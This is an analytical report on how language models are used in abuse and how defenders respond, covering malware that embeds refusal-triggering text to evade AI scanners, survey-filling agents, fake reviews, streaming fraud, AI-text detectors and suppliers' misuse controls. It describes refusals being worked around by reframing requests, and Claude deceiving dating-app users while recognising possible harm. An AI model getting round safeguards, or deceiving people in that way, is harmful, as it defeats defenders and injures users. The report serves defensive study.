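Antivirus companies and software developers increasingly use language models to read suspicious code, which gives attackers a new target. These scanners read the whole file, including comments that don't affect what the program does, so attackers can put text in them to influence the scanner.

The main addition on evasion in Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 report is malware containing text meant to make AI-based scanners refuse to inspect the rest. According to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780 used this technique. Google told The Hacker News for *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that the group did so only in DUSTMAKER, a password-stealing program in use since April, and not in the program it replaced. Google's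 November 2025 report had already listed FRUITSHELL, a program with text intended to get past AI-based security tools.

The security company ESET found a similar attempt by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, against a target in Ukraine. Several groups evidently now expect AI scanners. None of these accounts reports that a scanner stopped, so they show what attackers tried but can't be used to estimate how often evasion succeeds.

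Forbidden text embedded in malware can make a language model refuse to analyse it, but signatures and sandboxes have no refusal behaviour to trigger. An analysis included in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes the trick as practical against poorly designed systems that consult a language model first, and says that static and behavioural rules still work.

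One experiment suggests that language models are also harder to mislead than expected. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) planted deceptive comments in 100 code samples and asked eight models to look for security problems. The comments changed detection rates only slightly, and the changes could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered much more, with a gap of 20 to 40 percentage points between commercial and open-weight models. Of the four defences tested, checking a model's answers against a conventional code-analysis tool worked best, with a detection rate of 96.9%. Deleting all comments made the weaker models worse, presumably because honest comments help them understand the code.

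That experiment was about misleading a reviewer. A scanner that refuses to answer fails in a different way, and the remedy seems fairly simple. ESET recommends that no single language model should have the authority to declare code safe, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. If operators follow this advice, the attackers' text becomes a warning sign, since ordinary software has little reason to contain anything that makes a scanner refuse.

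### Speed in place of stealth

Google's two latest reports are mostly about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In one case from the September report, a criminal used several agents to build and launch an operation that stole thousands of passwords and other login credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider reports that Google saw no new hacking technique in the operation and considered the agents' speed and independence the important change.

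The operation did have some help in evading detection, but it came from using other people's infrastructure. The agents ran from a victim's cloud account, so their traffic came from legitimate network addresses, much as the loan campaign's emails came from a legitimate marketing service. The Hacker News describes another group, linked to China and suspected of running an open-weight model inside victims' cloud systems, where no model supplier could monitor the group's requests.

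A fast campaign can make a signature less useful even if the attacker disguises nothing. Suppose defenders need six hours to notice a new attack and distribute a signature, and the attacker reaches victims at a steady rate. A five-day campaign would hit 5% of its victims before the signature arrives, while a six-hour campaign would hit all of them. Automated defences such as domain blocklists can respond faster, but a response that waits for a person to investigate may come too late.

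The November report describes an AI agent that compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that hadn't installed it yet (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). This was the first time Google had seen attackers automate this work with no human involved.

The November findings on evasion, though, are fairly encouraging for defenders. Google says these systems currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Many of the attackers used publicly available security-testing tools, which defenders can also download and study. Google expects the systems to become stealthier as the models behind them improve, so these traces may not last.

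## Fake accounts, reviews, survey answers and streams

A seller posing as a customer can write "Arrived on time and works well," and the fake review will be identical to an honest one. Antivirus tools can run a suspicious program to see what it does, but a review has no behavior for a filter to observe. Fake survey answers and song plays can also look the same as real ones. Websites that collect these things therefore try to check whether each one comes from a real person acting in good faith.

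### What each check relies on

CAPTCHAs rely on people being better than programs at reading distorted text or recognising pictures. Hiring people to solve them added only a tenth of a cent to the cost of an account, at the price Motoyama and colleagues found. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite several studies reporting that language models can get past them too. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, a newer version, scores how a visitor behaves on the page instead of showing a puzzle.

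Surveys use attention questions, which might tell respondents to choose "disagree" whatever they think. Careless people miss the instruction, and their answers show that they weren't reading closely. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these questions to catch inattentive participants, not adversaries who adapt.

Checks on writing style assume that a machine's text reads differently from a person's. Checks on timing assume that people need a while to read and that they type unevenly. Payment and identity checks ask for something in limited supply, such as a purchase, a phone contract or a passport. (Deepfakes, meaning generated images or recordings of people, may weaken identity checks that compare a face with a document.)

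### An AI respondent in online surveys

The best-known test of survey checks comes from *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in PNAS. Westwood, a political scientist, built an AI agent that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and fills in surveys. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, education, income and other details, and it stored its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent.

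Westwood gave the agent 20 attention questions 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also tried to expose it with tasks that are easy for a model but nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of these. It imitated people less well on state capitals, naming 74.8% correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

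A survey cost about $0.05 to complete and would typically pay a human respondent $1.50, leaving a profit of $1.45 before the cost of getting an account.

To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without the part of the agent that moves the mouse and types into the page. The 99.8% therefore measures whether the model could work out the right answers, and gives little evidence of whether a website would notice how it entered them. Producing the right answers is clearly no longer an obstacle. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, found that even small open-weight models passed the attention checks in a mock survey every time.

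Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 extra supporters of the other candidate would reverse it.

### Keeping an account on a survey panel

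Survey companies and methodologists replied that answering a survey is much easier than staying on a panel, the pool of registered people a company draws its respondents from. Verasight lists its safeguards in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). Panel members need a US mobile number from a paid carrier and personal details that match public records. Verasight also checks their location, compares their answers across surveys and limits how many surveys they can take.

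Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between an agent that can complete a survey when someone gives it the link and one that can maintain an identity on a panel without human help. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the first. The distinction is sound, although PNAS rejected the reply, and one co-author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

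Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly right. He published the code that generates answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, which other researchers would need to find out how long his agent could last on a panel.

Limits on participation make a fake account take longer to recover its setup cost. If an account costs $20 to set up (an invented figure), it takes 14 surveys at $1.45 each to recover the money. If the panel allows two surveys a week, the account must go undetected for seven weeks to break even.

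People who want to distort a poll may not care about profit, but they need enough accounts for some to be invited. If a poll questions 1,600 randomly chosen members of a 100,000-member panel, they need about 1,875 accounts to get 30 fake respondents into it, which would cost $37,500 at the same price of $20 each. If anyone can join any survey, they need only 30 accounts, which would cost $600. Westwood likewise considers open-enrolment surveys the most exposed, and thinks polls that recruit people by postal address or random phone number are probably immune.

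### How many respondents are agents

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents. It found likely agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and in 1% or less on every other platform studied. In an earlier trial, Prolific's detector identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

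Most of the flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. When the researchers gave AI chatbots the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't verify it without access to the detector.

A university team has since put 12 tests for AI agents into one survey, described in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). They first gave it to three commercial AI agents and to 211 people in person, where nobody could secretly use an agent. Five tests were useful, meaning that fewer than 2% of the people but more than 40% of the agents failed each one. Ordinary attention questions and asking respondents whether they had used AI were not among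 the five.

| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People checked in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents working alone | 100% |
| Agents by six experts who didn't know the tests | 100% |
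| Agent by an expert who knew the tests | 0% (four tests only) |

The most effective test checked how respondents typed, including their speed, evenness and any unusual pasting. It caught every agent that worked alone except the one whose designer knew the tests. reCAPTCHA v3 was also one of the five tests, but adding it to the other four raised the share of respondents caught by at most 1.3 percentage points on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where the increase was 3 points.

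Some of the failures on the platforms must be human, because someone at home can paste an answer from a chatbot, which the people tested in person couldn't do. The platform figures therefore don't estimate how many agents there are, which probably explains why these rates are much higher than those in Prolific's count of agents specifically. Prolific's 6.0% is statistically indistinguishable from the in-person result, but Verasight's 8.6% differs significantly, so Verasight's checks evidently miss some respondents who behave suspiciously, whether or not any of them are agents.

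Zhang and colleagues' results weaken Westwood's conclusion that current detection methods are mostly obsolete. Commercial agents running an improved version of his instructions failed every time when they worked alone. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test his complete agent, which types one key at a time with simulated mistakes. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, failed only 66.7% of the time when a person assisted it, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.

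The agent that was never caught had an unusual advantage: its designer could practise on the actual survey. It didn't attempt reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken the terms of use. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money.

This may soon change. If the cost fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimate for benchmarks, completing a survey would cost about $0.48, less than half the payment. Someone trying to influence a poll could already afford it, since 52 surveys at $6.23 come to $324. The panel accounts and knowledge of the tests are harder for that person to get than the money.

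### Product reviews

Websites have less evidence to judge in a review than in a survey, because a review may be only a sentence or two long. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, took 25 real Amazon reviews and had o1, an OpenAI model, write 25 fake ones. They asked 300 UK adults to tell them apart. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially bad at recognising fake negative ones. The models tended to label most reviews as real.

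People did somewhat better in a public online quiz, averaging 9.71 out of 15, or 65%, across 7,066 responses (Lancaster University, *Text editions*, 2026). The quiz used different reviews, though, and people who choose to take it may be better at it than most. Even 65% accuracy would be too low for moderation. If 100 of 1,000 reviews were fake, a moderator who judged 65% of each kind correctly would remove 65 fake reviews and 315 real ones.

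A specially trained classifier can do far better under favourable conditions. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained one on machine-written reviews and got an F1 score of 99.98% on similar data. It did worse on a different collection of film reviews, news and Reddit posts. The near-perfect score probably reflects how well the classifier had learned patterns in the writing of particular models, so a seller might evade it by using a different model.

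Rewording a review doesn't change the account's history, which can help identify fakes. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, cite earlier work that found AI-generated reviews more often came from users with little history on the platform. A new account is only weak evidence on its own, though, since honest reviewers also start with no history. *TH-GNN* (2026), a paper on detecting groups of fake reviewers run by language models, argues that links between reviewers and products remain useful evidence even when the text is indistinguishable from a genuine customer's. It also criticises a leading text-based detector for ignoring coordination over time and for doing no better than chance when there is no text.

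Lerman and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in 13.8 million real reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones, before and after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model:

effect = (change in unverified reviews) − (change in verified reviews)

If the share of one-star reviews rises by 1 percentage point among unverified reviews and by 0.2 points among verified ones, the effect is 0.8 points. Subtracting the change in verified reviews removes anything that affected both groups, such as a bad week for deliveries.

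In the seven days after these events, unverified reviews became modestly more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The change came mainly from new models rather than price cuts, which makes sense if writing a short review already cost almost nothing. Reviews also arrived in short bursts after new models came out.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI to attack competitors. They also mention that Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism, since the researchers' data contained only the reviews left after moderation. Unhappy customers may also have used the new models to write honest complaints. The study covers only ten dates on which OpenAI changed prices or released models, and it can't identify who wrote any particular review, so it is at best suggestive evidence of fraud.

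Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy purchase verification. This would raise the cost of fake reviews, but by different amounts for sellers and their competitors. Suppose a product costs £20 and the marketplace keeps 15%. A seller who buys their own product to praise it loses £3 per review, plus any postage. A competitor who buys it to leave a bad review pays the full £20, mostly to the business they are attacking, unless they can get a refund. Either way, the purchase costs thousands of times as much as writing the review.

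### Music streaming

Deezer, a French music streaming service, faces the same problem with songs made by music generators rather than language models. The company has published figures on both AI-generated uploads and fake listening.

Michigan Public reported in August 2025 that Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 20% of uploads. By July 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported in April that these tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, and that 85% of those streams were fraudulent. These figures imply that genuine plays of AI tracks were about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

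Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations. It credits these measures for the AI tracks' low share of streams, but they can't be the whole explanation. Listeners choose from decades of recorded music, so any one day's uploads would get a small share of streams whoever made them. A fairer comparison would be with new tracks by unknown human musicians.

In a survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of respondents couldn't tell AI music from human-made music, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. Deezer's software can detect AI music, but Michigan Public noted that it recognised only songs made with certain tools and that people could get around it. Deezer's counts of AI tracks leave out any that the software misses, so the true numbers may be higher.

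Detecting false listening is a separate task from detecting AI music, because both human-made and AI-generated songs can have fake listeners or real fans. An AI music detector examines the recording, while detecting false listening requires examining the accounts that play it, for example to see whether they play music all day or whether thousands of them play the same obscure tracks.

AI music probably makes fake streams harder to spot. A million fake plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to only 100 plays each. Before music generators, somebody had to make or buy those songs. Fraudsters still need accounts for the fake listeners, and music generators don't provide them.

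Deezer (2026) reported that up to 85% of 2025 streams on the 13.4 million AI tracks it had flagged were fraudulent. It excluded those streams from royalty payments, which removes the motive for fraud where detection works. Uploads still roughly tripled in less than a year, so the safeguard has only partly worked. Uploaders may be losing money on Deezer but earning it on other services that receive the same tracks. Deezer may also be failing to detect some fraudulent streams, which would then be missing from its fraud figures.

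### Abilities, habits and things that cost money

| Check | What a faker needs | Can a model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Ability to recognise text or pictures | Yes, often |
| Attention question | Ability to follow an instruction | Yes |
| Style of a short review | Ability to write like a customer | Yes |
| Typing and timing | Human habits at the keyboard | Rarely, unless the designer knows the test |
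| Verified purchase | A transaction | No |
| Panel membership | A phone contract, matching records and a history | No |
| Payment for streams | Listening accounts that look genuine | Only the behaviour, not the accounts |

Websites can't fix the tests of ability by making them harder, because people fail them too. Zhang and colleagues rejected several tests that more than 16% of the people checked in person had failed. Westwood warns that harder questions would mostly exclude people with less education and non-native speakers. Removing them from a survey would replace one source of bias with another.

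Typing tests work because agents currently enter answers differently from people, but an agent could be made to type like a person. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detectors relying on text did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several traces of behaviour raised the average AUC by 0.14 over the best existing detector, though targeted instructions could remove any single trace. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests so that agents' designers can't prepare for them.

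Better language models don't make phone contracts or purchases cheaper. In Motoyama and colleagues' study, an account that needed a working phone number sold for at least 300 times as much as a basic Hotmail account. But people can sell identities that have already passed the checks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale. It also reports that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the survey payments. A language model can now fix their English, which removes one way to spot them.

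Identity checks show at most that a real person opened the account, and that person can still have a chatbot do the work. In a pilot study on Prolific, which checks its participants' identity documents, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Some will have had innocent reasons, so the share who pasted in a model's answer is probably well below 45%. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific, but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, gave model-written answers. They found no agents in either group, though browser agents weren't yet widely available.

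## Detecting that a machine wrote the text

If language models now write much of the abuse, an obvious answer is to filter out machine-written text. *Machine Learning and Watermarking for Accurate Detection of AI-Generated Phishing Emails* (Wall, 2025) describes a system that does this for email using an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text.

Early detectors were poor. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, OpenAI's January 2023 detector recognised only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it within six months. The best detectors are now far more accurate, at least on long English texts. The bigger problem for a filter is that honest people use the same models as spammers, so knowing that a machine wrote a message doesn't show that it is spam.

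### Trained detectors, statistical tests and watermarks

A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from labelled examples of human and machine writing, much as a spam filter learns from labelled mail. Its developer needs a large, varied collection of both kinds of writing and has to keep adding text from new models. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way.

Statistical tests measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text one token at a time and estimates the probability of each token given the ones before it. For a text of N tokens, the average surprise is

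surprise = −(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

One way to detect machine-written text is to run it through a language model and average the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. The score is about 1.4 if every token has a probability of one in four, and 3.0 if every token has a probability of one in twenty. Machine-written text tends to score lower than human writing because language models favour probable words. The defender needs a model to compute the scores and some human writing to set the threshold, but no examples of machine writing.

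Setting the threshold is difficult because some human writing is also very predictable. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured surprise in Czech texts. Human-written texts from a national collection, mostly news and magazines, averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's versions averaged 2.14. But thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, so a threshold halfway between the first two figures would wrongly flag most of the abstracts.

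A watermark is a pattern that a model's supplier adds while the model generates text. In one common design, the software divides the vocabulary into two lists and nudges the model towards words on the "green" one. Anyone who knows the lists can count the green words. If ordinary writing is half green, a 200-word text would have about 100 green words, and the probability of 130 or more by chance is well below one in 10,000. A 20-word text with the same proportion would have 13 green words, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 13% of the time.

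A watermark works only if the model's supplier adds the pattern and gives defenders a way to check for it. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, ran a watermark test on text from models that had added no watermark, and the test flagged machine writing no more often than human writing. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, points out that Google's SynthID watermark doesn't help detect text from ChatGPT. A supplier also can't make people who run an open-weight model on their own computers add a watermark.

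### Error rates in recent tests

Epoch AI tested three detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages predated 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a simple request and another 297 in the style of a particular author.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, simple request | Machine passages missed, imitating an author |
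|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, with the detectors missing 24% to 29% of them. Even with no false positives in 495 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which would matter to an email provider.

A larger test with newer models gave similar results. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only the text and a set of questions, each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer, but Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion.

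The detectors did worse on human-written texts that a model had rewritten or polished. In a smaller sample, the leading general-purpose models detected the machine's wording in 77% to 81% of these texts. They are the closest match to reworded spam, so the 97% probably overstates how much reworded spam a detector would catch.

Many other products are much less accurate. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) tested the five most popular commercial detectors on about 6,000 computer security papers from before ChatGPT and machine-written versions of the same papers. Two did well, but across the five, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 68.6% of the human-written papers and missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the machine-written ones. Detectors can also fail on text in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged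 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh and tended to score human writing as more machine-like than machine writing.

### Short texts

Most of these tests used texts of several hundred words, but many comments, reviews and scam messages have fewer than fifty. A statistical test averages over tokens, so its score is noisier when there are fewer of them. Janga and Zhan worked out what happens when an operator sets a threshold on texts of n₀ tokens and applies it to texts of n tokens:

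false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the average human score at the original length, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. A 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens corresponds to z = 2.33. With the same threshold, the false positive rate is 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

The formula assumes that the average score of human texts is the same at every length. This is true of Binoculars, a test that compares the predictions of two models, but not of every detector. When Janga and Zhan set the Binoculars threshold on 200-token texts, aiming for 5% false positives, the test wrongly flagged 29% of human texts of 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length fixed this, but Binoculars then caught only 59% of machine-written texts at 200 tokens and 11% at 10.

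Commercial detectors perform better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) included some Amazon reviews of under 50 words in a test with four language models of the time. On these short reviews, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of those written by humans and missed at most 1.5% of those written by any one model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0% and missed up to 13.4%. The samples were small, but if the 1.9% is about right, a site using Pangram would wrongly flag about 1,900 of every 100,000 short reviews written by humans.

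### People writing in a second language

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they penalise non-native writers. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, the source of this complaint, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English test essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, which can lead a statistical test to misclassify it as machine-written. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, cautions that these figures may not hold for current systems.

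Detectors aren't inevitably biased against non-native writers. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias. Non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native speakers', apparently because their grammatical mistakes affected predictability more than their limited vocabulary did.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simpler statistical test. Native-speaking editors had polished the same manuscripts, and their edits changed the false positive rate by less than two percentage points for ten of the detectors. Non-native phrasing therefore can't explain most of the false positives. The detectors' default thresholds may not suit academic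 prose, though the study had no manuscripts by native writers for comparison.

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) found that three popular tools disadvantaged non-native authors, but it used only 72 articles. The detector company Turnitin has reported such a disadvantage only on texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). If that is right, the risk is greatest for the short messages that filters mostly handle. An operator would have to test its detector on its own users' writing to find out.

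All these error rates are for undisguised text. Rewriting the text with a second model has defeated trained detectors, statistical tests and watermarks in published experiments, including those in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025).

### Why machine authorship says little about intent

Even a perfect detector might not help a filter. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a million messages are harmful. If language models wrote half of the harmful messages and half of the legitimate ones, blocking everything machine-written would stop 5,000 harmful messages and 495,000 legitimate ones. Harmful messages would make up 1% of what the filter blocked and 1% of what it let through, so it would do no better than blocking half the messages at random.

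In a naive Bayes filter, machine authorship would add log(0.5 / 0.5), or zero, to the score. The next table shows what happens when the shares differ and the detector still makes no mistakes.

| Machine-written share of harmful messages | Machine-written share of legitimate messages | Harmful messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked | Harmful share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
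| 50% | 50% | 5,000 | 495,000 | 1% |
| 90% | 50% | 9,000 | 495,000 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8.3% |

Even in the last row, the filter would block 11 legitimate messages for each harmful one. Detecting machine authorship could still improve a score that also uses sender reputation and links, but it helps less as more honest people use language models.

Many people already use language models for legitimate writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) documents this in journalism, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does so in university applications. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of published academic work. Neither flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero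 9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of these may be false positives, but much of the increase probably reflects real use. Because legitimate writers use models too, Barracuda's estimate that models write at least 51% of the spam it detects isn't enough to justify blocking machine-written mail.

Karr and colleagues also had a language model polish the original abstracts, as an author might before submitting one. The detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the polished abstracts, depending on the detector and the period. They flagged fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts that the team had put through a commercial tool for disguising AI text. A filter that acted on these scores would mostly penalize people who had not tried to hide their use of AI. Blocking code for its machine-made style would have the same drawback.

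Machine-written text has no settled definition. In some of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used, a document counts as machine-written once a model has changed about 2% of its words, whereas Pangram's label requires more editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found very few false positives among essays written before ChatGPT when it counted only "AI" verdicts. Also counting "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false-positive rate roughly tenfold.

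The objection is weaker where a website wants people's own words. If a survey respondent pastes in a model's output, the answer is worthless whatever the motive. The case is less clear for product reviews, because a real customer may have used a model to edit an honest complaint.

### What detectors are good for

Detectors are better at estimating the machine-written share of a large collection than at judging single messages, because an analyst can correct a total for known error rates without knowing which verdicts were wrong. The formula is the same as for Barracuda's spam. If a detector flags 20% of a collection, catches 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share is about 18%. But the error rates have to be measured on similar texts, ideally ones from before ChatGPT.

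*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both wrongly flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. These figures imply that at least one detector wrongly flagged more than 5% of the pages, a much higher rate than in the tests on tidier collections. Counting only pages that both flagged would reduce false positives to 0.3% but miss more machine-written pages, so the correction has to allow for those misses.

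Estimates still depend on the choice of detector. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI in the newspaper study, GPTZero judged 108 to be human-written. Price is another reason to check samples rather than every message. Desai and colleagues estimate that, at standard prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words each costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Even the cheaper option costs about 2.7 cents per document, while rewording a short text costs roughly a tenth of a cent.

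Detectors may also help link variants of one campaign by identifying which company's model wrote them. Given only the text, two leading models identified the right company for 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For models from eight other developers, they were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 for Claude. These texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, so the method may not work on short spam. Because millions of people use the same few models, a shared model suggests a single campaign only alongside other evidence, such as a hundred new accounts reviewing the same product in one week.

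The simplest way to detect machine-written text is to look for leftovers, such as a chatbot's introductory remark pasted in with the text. Pratama mentions that researchers have published pasted chatbot output without disclosing it, and that journals later retracted some of the papers. This check catches only people who don't read what they paste, but an ordinary signature can find known phrases of this kind even in a text too short for a detector. A leftover in a message from a supposed customer or journalist can justify a closer look at the account.

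## Controls at the companies that supply the models

The company that runs a language model receives the user's request as well as the finished text, while an AI-text detector has only the text. The company could therefore, in principle, stop the rewriting before the text reaches any filter. Most public evidence on how well this works comes from the companies' own reports on AI misuse.

### From refusals to shared warnings

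The first control is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of such requests with suitable replies until it tends to decline similar ones. This works best when the harm is obvious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian hacker building malware and phishing pages. Anthropic's model, Claude, refused nine out of ten of the hacker's openly malicious requests.

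Determined users respond to refusals by presenting their requests differently. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that attackers claim to work in trusted professions. When Claude refused requests from a company selling election manipulation in Malaysia, the company negotiated milder wording and carried on. Models may also fail to refuse requests for rewording. GPT-4o, admittedly a 2024 model, reworded phishing emails for Afane and colleagues after a simple instruction.

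Suppliers can also run a classifier on each request before the model answers, and another on the answer before the user receives it. Because these classifiers are separate, a supplier can update them without retraining the model. Like spam filters, they involve a tradeoff between misses and false positives. Anthropic reports its clearest successes with them in biology, where they screen for a fairly narrow range of dangerous content, but scam emails have no such distinctive subject matter.

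Suppliers monitor accounts for patterns across many requests, as well as for suspicious payment details and network addresses. One operation in Bangladesh always asked Claude for the same unusual batch of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions. If an account looks suspicious, Anthropic can ask its owner for proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. But monitoring requires records of requests, and some business services promise not to keep any. Anthropic found a platform using such a service to hide what its customers were asking for.

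After banning users, a supplier can send other companies indicators, which are traces such as web domains and account names that may help those companies recognise the same people. OpenAI, for example, gave Anthropic a tip about a banned user who had come back. Anthropic then found an account on its own service used to write Kenyan political posts in batches of 50.

### Ordinary requests with a hidden purpose

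People routinely ask language models to polish emails and restructure code. Whether such a request is misuse often depends on how the result is used, which the supplier usually can't observe. Google Threat Intelligence Group made this point about HONESTCUE, the malware that obtained part of its code from Gemini. Hardly anyone would have called the request malicious without knowing that malware had sent it.

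The Iranian hacker got further with requests that each looked like normal web development. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian buyer's requests for price quotes and tender documents seemed "individually mundane", though the buyer was evading trade controls.

Some requests aimed to hide machine authorship. A Russian operator who supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic told Claude to avoid formatting that looks machine-written, and the Kenyan account asked for posts that sounded more human. Someone worried about a stilted cover letter might ask for the same thing.

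The hardest case was a network of more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, Claude posed as invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users who thought they were talking to humans. The apps' instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it. In a few conversations, Claude noted in its reasoning that the user might be harmed but stayed in character.

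Account monitoring can help because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a scammer, and that 10% of scammers' requests, but only 1% of other people's, are for a more urgent payment reminder. If an account's first k requests are all of this kind, then

odds that it belongs to a scammer = (1 / 999) × (10% / 1%)ᵏ

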